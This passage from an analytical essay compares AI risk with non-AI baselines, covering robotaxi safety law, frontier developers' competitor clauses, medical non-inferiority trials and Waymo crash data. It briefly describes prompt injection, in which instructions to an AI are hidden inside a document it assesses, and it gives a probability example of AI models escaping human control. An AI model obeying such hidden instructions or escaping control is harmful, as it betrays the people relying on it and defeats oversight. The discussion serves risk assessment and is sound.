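Assessors need to fix the groups in advance. If they test 20 independent groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off even if none is. Real patterns can also be ambiguous. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But the district is also one of the city's busiest areas for emergency calls, so the number alone does not show that the cars treated its residents worse.

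Another condition is that the computer should almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person. Courts do not excuse a driver for running a red light and killing someone just because the driver has saved other lives, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a manufacturer differently. They also want safety records to include crashes in which somebody else was mostly at fault, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver and never be blamed.

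Koopman and Widen also ask companies to follow the industry's own safety standards, although US law does not require carmakers to do so. They argue that these standards leave the choice of technology open and only require developers to analyse and reduce hazards, so they reject the objection, which companies sometimes raise, that standards stifle innovation. Following the standards gives some reason to expect a low fatality rate years before the vehicles have driven enough miles to measure it.

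In a more recent essay, Koopman treats each condition as a constraint the car must satisfy. A very low death rate cannot make up for blocking fire engines, but a car that meets every constraint does not have to be perfect. He also wants to count risk per person as well as per mile, because cheap robotaxis could draw passengers away from safer buses and trains.

This approach can lead to more deaths. A regulator who enforced the rule on risk transfer would reject Goodall's vehicle, even though it saved 900 lives. Koopman accepts that deployment may have to start with options that save somewhat fewer people. His prediction that the public would demand this is plausible and fits the British participants' focus on behaviour, but he supports it mostly with imagined cases.

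### Positive risk balance and unreasonable risk

Engineers also disagree about how positive risk balance relates to the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. According to Koopman and Widen, manufacturers in practice identify hazards one by one and reduce the risk from each until it is no longer unreasonable. The standard contains no explicit instruction to add up the risk of the whole vehicle and compare it with human driving.

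A car can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Tesla had to recall cars it had programmed to roll slowly through stop signs, and the regulator did not need to show that the cars crashed more often than human drivers. Koopman imagines a fleet in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. These cars may have no specific defect to recall, but a city full of them could be much more dangerous than one with the usual mixture of drivers.

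Francesca Favarò, a safety researcher at Waymo, argued in 2021 that people were using "positive risk balance" in two senses, and that the two could complement each other. In 2023, she and her colleagues set out Waymo's safety case, with absence of unreasonable risk as the overall goal and several criteria under it. As written, the safety case is close to Koopman and Widen's position. But they complain that Waymo's public messages put the comparison with human drivers first, and that people in the industry often presume that a positive balance means no unreasonable risk remains.

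The examples of the stop signs and the 18-year-old drivers suggest that regulators need both tests. Examining each hazard lets them find dangerous behaviour before there are enough crashes to compare. They also need the comparison to detect performance that is mediocre overall but has no single cause.

### The wording of current law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that roads in Great Britain will be safer than they would otherwise be. The draft principles set the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), describes the careful and competent standard as higher than that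 of the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

Passing the first comparison does not guarantee passing the second. Automated cars could match careful drivers on every trip and still increase deaths if people used them instead of trains or travelled more. The Act requires the government to check for this kind of outcome in yearly reports after the vehicles are on the road.

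The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, and rejected it for now. Early fleets will be too small for statistically significant results, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. Authorisation will instead depend on whether a vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would. Under one of the ten draft principles, vehicles must also avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, which is weaker than forbidding any increase. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, the transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics.

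The UN regulation on automated driving combines the two ideas that engineers have argued over. It requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to have safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". In June 2026, the UK government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (The Straits Times, 2026) refers to its adoption in a summary, and says that China will require automated systems to match the safety of human drivers.

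US federal vehicle standards include no such comparison. The regulator orders recalls for specific defects that pose an unreasonable risk. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the government was working in July on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must judge the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be acceptable. The provider must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The article does not require the system to be safer than the process without AI. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle approval rules.

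The phrase about feasibility came out of a dispute. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable because it gave developers no principled place to stop. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on similar wording that left no room for economic considerations. Certifiers then complained that they did not know when a manufacturer had done enough, and some consultants told clients to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which let developers consider what was reasonable and weigh costs against benefits. The final wording limits the duty to what is technically feasible but doesn't specify how much a feasible measure may cost.

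| Rule | What the AI must achieve | Comparison | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | At least equal safety, and safer roads overall | Careful and competent drivers; roads without automated vehicles | Act passed in 2024; draft principles went to consultation |
| UN regulation | No unreasonable risk, and at least equal safety | A competent and careful driver | Expected to take effect in early 2027 |
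| China's rules | Equal safety | Human drivers | Apply from 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Acceptable residual risk | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

### When the rules conflict

The same technology can pass one rule and fail another. With 40,000 road deaths a year among about 340 million people, the average American's yearly risk of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,500. If every car became 10% safer, the risk would fall to about 1 in 9,400. That risk would meet a no-worse standard but exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000 that UK regulators use for nuclear power stations. In Great Britain, where the yearly risk is roughly 1 in 40,000, the same improvement would meet both standards.

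The four cases in this table are hypothetical. The figures are the yearly chance of death for a member of the public who is exposed to the danger.

| Activity | Without AI | With AI | No worse? | Ten times safer? | Within 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying dam | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Level crossing | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical plant | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 60,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
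| Metro line | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | No | No | Yes |

To satisfy a comparison and a fixed limit together, an AI must meet the stricter of the two:

R_A ≤ the smaller of k × R_N and L

where R_A is the residual risk with AI, R_N is the residual risk without it, and L is the limit. With L at 1 in 10,000, the limit is the stricter test for an equally safe AI whenever the baseline risk is above 1 in 10,000. If the AI must be ten times safer, the limit becomes the stricter test only above 1 in 1,000.

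The chemical plant meets the no-worse standard and the fixed limit, but if a cheap guard would reduce the remaining risk tenfold, ALARP would still require the owner to add it.

At the dam, the fixed limit rules out an AI that halves the risk. If 10,000 people live below the dam and it stays in use, refusing the AI means about ten deaths a year instead of five. The limit would protect those people only if the regulator also applied it to the dam without AI and ordered the owner to repair or close the dam. Whether to use the AI in the meantime is a separate decision, which is better made by comparing the risk with and without it.

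The metro line is the reverse case. For a million regular passengers, the AI raises the expected number of deaths from one every five years to one every two years. The risk is still within the range that UK regulators call broadly acceptable, and the passengers might accept it in return for more frequent trains. But the old process shows that a lower risk is achievable, and a rule that AI must make the activity safer would not allow it.

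## Choosing the baseline

The no-worse standard and the margin standard both compare an AI with the process without it. Most activities have several processes that could serve as that baseline, and the choice among them can matter more to the result than how good the AI is.

In a hypothetical control room, operators watch a gas pipeline for leaks. The company plans to have two operators on every shift, but it is short of staff and a third of shifts have only one. Two operators together miss 10 leaks in 1,000 and one alone misses 40, so in practice the operators miss about 20 in 1,000 overall. The company wants to staff every shift with one operator and an AI system instead, which together miss 15 in 1,000.

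| Non-AI baseline | Leaks missed per 1,000 | Is the AI, at 15, no worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The room as it runs today | 20 | Yes |
| Two operators on every shift | 10 | No |
| Two of the most careful operators on every shift | 6 | No |
| Today's staff with better leak sensors, for the same money | 8 | No |

### Four choices that decide the result

To predict how many leaks a pipeline company will miss next year, an assessor should compare the AI with the operators it would replace, who may be better or worse than average. If the company starts with the day shift, where its best operators work, an AI that beats the average operator could still miss more leaks than the people it replaces. A careful operator is a better benchmark for what people living near the pipeline can fairly expect, and UK law uses this benchmark for automated cars. But a regulator who uses only this benchmark will sometimes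 reject an AI that is less safe than a careful operator but would have prevented accidents because it is safer than the current operators.

Using current staffing as the baseline gives the company an incentive to leave jobs unfilled. If it did so until every shift had only one operator, the baseline would worsen to 40 missed leaks, and an AI that missed 39 would pass. An assessor can guard against this by using staffing records from before the company started planning for AI. If the company's licence requires two operators, running shifts with fewer breaks the rules, so the understaffed room should not be the baseline. But if there are no trained people to hire, refusing the AI leaves residents with the understaffed room, so that is the fair comparison.

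The process with AI also has to be measured as it runs in practice. If the figure of 15 came from tests with a rested, attentive operator beside the AI, the figure for an ordinary night shift might be 25.

Today's process may be too easy a baseline, because an owner who can afford an AI could spend the money on something else. In this example, the sensors would prevent more missed leaks than the AI would. But opponents of any AI can imagine a better alternative that nobody will ever build, so an assessor could reasonably count an alternative only if somebody sells it, there is evidence that it works and the owner can afford it. If the owner can afford both the sensors and the AI, the assessor should compare the room with both to the room with sensors alone.

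The last choice is whether to fix the baseline at one date or update it. A fixed baseline prevents the drift that occurs when each new version only has to match the previous one. But a fixed number can become misleading. If the pipeline corrodes and its leaks become harder to detect, then in five years the old process might miss 30 leaks in 1,000, and an AI that missed 25 would wrongly appear to have made things worse. It is better to hold the process constant, including its staffing and equipment, and re-estimate how it would perform in current conditions. This gets harder over the years, partly because operators who work with AI may lose the skill to work without it.

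An updated baseline should include new non-AI methods, such as sensors that other pipeline companies have since adopted, but not the AI itself. If last year's result with AI becomes the baseline, nobody is checking whether the process is still safer than it would be without AI.

### When nobody knows how good the baseline is

Many organisations have never measured how often their existing process goes wrong. Chen and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, give four reasons why the right answers needed to measure this may be missing. Some are unknowable, because a court that keeps a defendant in jail never finds out what he would have done on bail. Some come late, as when a supplier's fraud surfaces years after a government approved the supplier. Others would take too much of experts' time, with hours spent on every case. And some organisations could easily collect the answers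 but do not want to track their own staff's performance.

An organisation in the last group can start keeping records before it brings in AI. The pipeline company could feed simulated leaks into the control room for a few months and count how many the operators miss.

When the right answers are expensive to determine, an assessor can run both processes on the same cases and have experts check only the disagreements. Suppose an AI and a human inspector each judge whether 1,000 welds are sound, and they disagree on 60. Experts find that the AI was right on 40 of these and the inspector on the other 20. The AI made 20 fewer errors, even though nobody knows how many bad welds both passed. This is enough to apply a no-worse standard if all errors are equally serious, but not to apply a fixed limit on errors, which requires knowing the total.

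Sometimes the baseline can only be estimated as a rough range. If the control room misses somewhere between 5 and 40 leaks in 1,000, we can't tell whether an AI that misses 15 is safer. Uncertainty about the old process isn't evidence that the AI is better, so the company should have to show that the AI misses no more than 5, or else narrow the range. This rule can keep a bad process running while the company collects better measurements, so it works best where that would take months rather than years.

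### Comparing without right answers

Chen and colleagues propose a way to compare two processes when nobody has the right answers for either. Their framework, MARIA, starts from the difference

MR = R_new − R_baseline

where MR is marginal risk and R covers each risk on the assessor's list separately. Since the assessor can't measure R directly, MARIA uses three kinds of comparison in its place.

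The first kind, predictability, covers how consistent a system's answers are. The assessor gives the system the same case several times, or rewords the case without changing its meaning, and measures how much the answers vary. This test doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a pressure gauge stuck at a normal reading would get a perfect score.

Capability covers how well and how fast a system does its job, including its scores on standard benchmarks and its agreement with human reviewers. Chen and colleagues also treat high capability as a sign of potential harm if nobody controls the system, so a better score does not necessarily mean less risk.

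To test for interaction dominance, the systems play games against each other. In a persuasion duel, each tries to change the other's beliefs and loses points for changing its own without good reason. In other games, a system predicts its opponent's next move, or compresses a message so that it can still be reconstructed. These games may expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, but a persuasive system isn't necessarily correct. Chen and colleagues envisage thousands of matches in parallel, which would be impractical with a team of people as the baseline.

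MARIA also assumes that the existing process is tolerable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people often accept a process only because it has not yet failed badly or because they have nothing better. Their acceptance is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, which can easily be absent from thirty years of records.

In their case study, Chen and colleagues also assumed that the AI would bring no new kind of risk that overwhelmed existing safeguards. But a risk comparison is meant in large part to test that assumption. The same case study identified a new danger, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI inside a document it has to assess.

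MARIA is therefore more useful for rejecting an AI than for approving one. The owner has good reason to reject an AI if its judgement changes when somebody reorders the paragraphs of an application, but an AI that passes this test may still be consistently wrong.

### The tender-evaluation case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to government purchasing. Two officials normally score each supplier's bid and settle any differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one official. The team did not train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with the officials simply by copying their habits.

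Pairs of two humans and pairs of one human and one AI assessed 200 synthetic tenders. The human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0% of their reviews on average, and the human-AI pairs in 2.8%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the AI process was no worse and that the government could safely adopt it.

The difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. If each tender counted once, a difference of 0.2 percentage points across 200 tenders would be less than half a tender. The margin of error on a 3% rate from 200 independent cases is about 2.4 percentage points either way, which is twelve times the difference.

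Lee and colleagues also set an acceptance threshold of 5%. They present it as a limit on the difference between the two processes' inconsistency rates, but compare it with the AI process's own rate of 2.8%. Under that test, an AI pair that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would pass even if the human pair's rate was only 0.5%. Applying the limit to the difference would not be strict either, since inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8%.

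A larger trial would not solve the main problem, which is that two assessors can agree and both be wrong. Suppose ten of the 200 tenders contain a forged safety certificate. One official spots five of them and the other official spots the other five. They disagree about all ten, so a third person looks at each one. Now suppose an AI replaces the second official and spots the same five forgeries as the first. The AI is as accurate as the person it replaced, and inconsistency falls from 5% to zero, but the other five forgeries go unnoticed.

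Disagreement is a safeguard in this process because it sends difficult cases to a third reviewer. An AI could weaken that safeguard by agreeing with its human partner more than a second human would. Chen and colleagues studied a similar case and found that human-AI pairs generally agreed less than pairs of humans did, and that the AI might favour large suppliers. More disagreement would give the third reviewer more work but would not necessarily make decisions worse.

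Lee and colleagues measured consistency because real tenders have no definitive correct score. Their tenders were synthetic, however, so a follow-up study could plant known faults, such as a missing certificate or an impossible price, and count how many each pair finds. This would measure some of the errors that matter, though it wouldn't settle questions of judgement.

### When the baseline is a state of the world

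An AI system introduced into a control room can be compared with how the room operated before. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, often has no single process to replace. If the concern is that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the baseline is what that person could do without AI, using search engines, textbooks and expert help. Because these resources change over time, someone has to choose a date for the baseline.

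Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a pre-AI baseline from a post-AI one. The first excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023, while the second includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

The pre-AI and post-AI baselines can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a group of amateurs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon with pre-AI tools, 8 in 1,000 with the best model already on sale, and 9 in 1,000 with a new model. The new model makes success nine times as likely compared with the pre-AI baseline, but only 12.5% more likely compared with the post-AI baseline.

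Both leading US developers use a baseline from an earlier year in at least one of their danger thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for models that give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. OpenAI's date is stricter because Anthropic's baseline does not count help that a 2023 model could already give.

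A pre-AI baseline also becomes harder to use as time passes. Researchers will struggle to find volunteers who work as people did in 2021, and both threats and defences change. If AI has helped to fix many security flaws, conditions in 2021 are a poor guide to how much damage a hacker could do today.

### Weaker safeguards because a competitor has them

The post-AI baseline matters most in practice when a company uses it to decide how much protection its own model needs. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

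The companies worded their baselines quite differently. Google DeepMind could lower the security around a model if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not happen without the model, so a second, equally dangerous model might not reach it. Microsoft and Amazon measured how much a model added to existing tools, which could include other companies' models.

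OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, had the most conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

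Anthropic widened its exception over time. In 2023, according to Williams and colleagues, the company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting the government. From October 2024, it might also loosen them if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the stricter measures on its own, so it has less need for an exception. The version that took effect in July was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

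The new policy adds conditions for using marginal risk. If Anthropic thinks that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and a separate oversight trust must both approve the risk report. Conversely, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

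In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its competitor clause, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

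### Does a second dangerous model add risk?

Competitor clauses rest on the idea that a second dangerous model adds little to the danger from the first. This may be true for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get complete instructions from one model, a refusal from another may frustrate biology students without making anyone safer.

Williams and colleagues point out that this works only if the terrorist knows about the first model and can easily switch to it. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because models have different strengths.

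The argument fails more clearly for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot with weak safeguards has a million users and gives dangerous medical advice to 1 in 100,000 of them, it harms ten people. If a competitor with 100 million users weakens its safeguards to the same level, it harms 1,000 more. The risk of losing control also grows with the number of models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

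A company also has to know that its competitor's model is as capable as it seems and that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and they have trouble assessing even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Commercial pressure could also tempt a company to overrate a competitor's model and underrate the competitor's safeguards.

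### How small steps add up

Even accurate comparisons can let risk build up. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 before modern AI. Three companies each release four models a year, and each company accepts a release if it raises the current risk by no more than 2%. Every release raises the risk by the full 2%.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Increase from the latest release | Increase since before modern AI |
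|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 12 (one year) | 1.27 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% |
| 36 (three years) | 2.04 in 1,000 | 2% | 104% |
| 60 (five years) | 3.28 in 1,000 | 2% | 228% |

After five years the risk has more than tripled, although no company has broken its rule. If a regulator had instead capped the total increase at 50% of the pre-AI risk, the 21st release would have exceeded the cap.

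*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can also get around a limit on each step by taking smaller steps. Under the 2% rule, a model that raised the risk by 10% would fail, but the company could reach the same level with five smaller releases. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers clarify which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

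### The case for marginal risk and the case against it

The best reason to use marginal risk is that it describes what a decision changes. If a company cancels its model, its competitors' models still exist. Marginal risk is also generally easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible approach and object mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline.

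Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This could leave the world more dangerous than if the careful developer had continued. Anthropic wrote in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, but any developer could use it to justify continuing, since each can believe that it is the careful one.

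The essay's moral objection is that other people's recklessness does not usually excuse one's own. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its work does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

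A reader of the essay replied with a calculation meant to show how small one developer's contribution can be. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

The same numbers are also a strong argument against relying on marginal risk. Each of the three developers can correctly say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points. Those reductions add up to 8.64 points, but the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three withdrew. More than 90% of that risk is therefore not counted in any developer's marginal risk. Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any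 two would have caused his disease. Precautions at just one mine would not have prevented it, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable.

The right baseline therefore depends partly on who is deciding. A single company cannot bring back the world before modern AI, so a post-AI baseline can help it predict the effect of its own release. That baseline cannot show that the release meets a condition about risk without AI, because it includes competitors' models, which are also AI. A government that can restrict every developer could bring about a world with fewer dangerous models, so it should compare the total risk with a pre-AI baseline. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading developers, combined with government intervention, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

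## Measuring the difference in trials and on the road

The cleanest way to compare a process with AI to the chosen baseline is to assign people to one or the other at random. If a computer randomly assigns half of a large group of patients to care with AI and half to care without it, the two halves will be alike on average in age, health and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If their results then differ by more than chance can explain, the AI is almost certainly the reason.

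### Testing for "not much worse"

Most medical trials ask whether a new treatment is better than the old one. If such a trial finds no significant difference, that doesn't show that the two are equally good, because a small trial will usually miss a difference even when there is one. A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on the new process. Before it starts, the researchers choose a margin, which is the largest worsening they would accept. Afterwards they calculate

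r = rate of bad outcomes with AI ÷ rate without AI

and a 95% confidence interval for r, which has a lower bound as well as an upper one. With a margin of 20%, the AI passes only if the whole interval lies below 1.2. These results are hypothetical:

| 95% interval for r | Conclusion with a 20% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Non-inferior, and better than the baseline |
| 0.85 to 1.15 | Non-inferior, but could be slightly better or slightly worse |
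| 1.05 to 1.15 | Non-inferior, although worse than the baseline |
| 0.70 to 1.40 | Not shown to be non-inferior, because the trial was too small |

In the third row, the AI passes even though the trial showed that it does more harm than the old process. A 20% margin therefore sets k, the share of the old risk that may remain, to 1.2, which is looser than a no-worse standard. To hold the AI to k = 1, the researchers would need the whole interval to lie at or below 1, which in practice means showing that the AI is better.

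### Breast screening in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports a non-inferiority trial of this kind. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

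The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The margin was 20%.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
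| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI narrowly passed. The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are also compatible with 18% more, or about 17 extra cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. If the true reduction is 12%, the trial would have needed about 570,000 women to have even a 50% chance of ruling out any increase.

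The gain in sensitivity was significant, but it is a less direct measure of harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Detection therefore rose by 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening round anyway, and a few might never have made anyone ill. The panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

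The AI achieved this without sending many more healthy women for tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. The radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do.

All of this applies to version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 1.7 gave its highest score to 87.1%. In the Swedish trial, mammograms with the highest score went to a second radiologist, so an update would change which women got two readers. The newer version looks better, but no randomised trial has tested it.

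### What made the trial possible

Few dangerous activities allow a trial like this. A government could not, for example, give an AI control of half its missile bases and count the accidental launches. In the screening trial, interval cancers were common enough that the two groups had about 175 in total. Missed cancers could still be caught, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and a woman might notice a lump or return for the next round. Each error also harmed only one person, and the existing process already missed about a quarter of cancers.

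The margin also depends on how much harm people will tolerate while they wait for an answer. Doctors might accept a small chance of a few more interval cancers in exchange for 44% less work reading scans. The same 20% margin applied to all US road fatalities would allow 8,000 more deaths a year.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

For rarer accidents, the evidence is usually a record in which nothing has happened. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each mile, flight-hour or demand, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n of them is

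(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a vehicle drives n miles without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below p per mile, a developer needs about 3/p miles without a failure.

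*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Exposure needed without a failure |
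|---|---|
| A trip at a chemical plant fails in at most 1 of 2,000 demands | 6,000 demands |
| No more than 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the rate reported for US drivers | 3.9 million miles |
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| No more than one failure in a billion flight-hours | 3 billion flight-hours |

Even 10,000 aircraft flying without a break would take 34 years to fly the hours in the last row. A margin standard multiplies the hours or miles required, so a car that had to be ten times safer than human drivers would have to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

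A single failure makes the record much weaker. After one failure the upper bound is 4.7/n, and after two it is 6.3/n. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far imperfect cars would have to drive. If λ_H is the human death rate and λ_A the true rate for the cars, the distance that gives an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence is

n = λ_A × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ_H − λ_A))²

This comes to about 11 billion miles for cars that are 20% safer and 215 billion for cars that are 5% safer. The distance grows as the AI gets closer to the baseline because smaller differences are harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test would need less driving. If regulators accepted a 20% margin, the formula would give 2.8 billion miles for cars that are 20% safer, a quarter of the original distance.

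Aerospace and software researchers had reached the same conclusion more than twenty years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. They also asked whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

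Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) regretted that the RAND report cited neither paper, but thought the report's calculations still held.

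Protection that acts only occasionally is easier to test. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 16 months. A trip at the hypothetical plant is this kind of system, and engineers who could simulate one emergency a minute would get through 6,000 in 100 hours. They couldn't shorten the testing of a controller that adjusts the feed all day in this way. The simulated emergencies also have to vary as real ones do, because repeating one emergency 6,000 times only tests whether the program handles that one.

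### Waymo's record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driving without a human at the wheel. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
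|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are based on Waymo's counts and assume the human figures are exact, so they allow for chance in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark. The overall result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of driverless crashes, reports that the reduction in injury crashes was already 80% when Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles.

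The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash. These are the main types among the injury crashes:

| Type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
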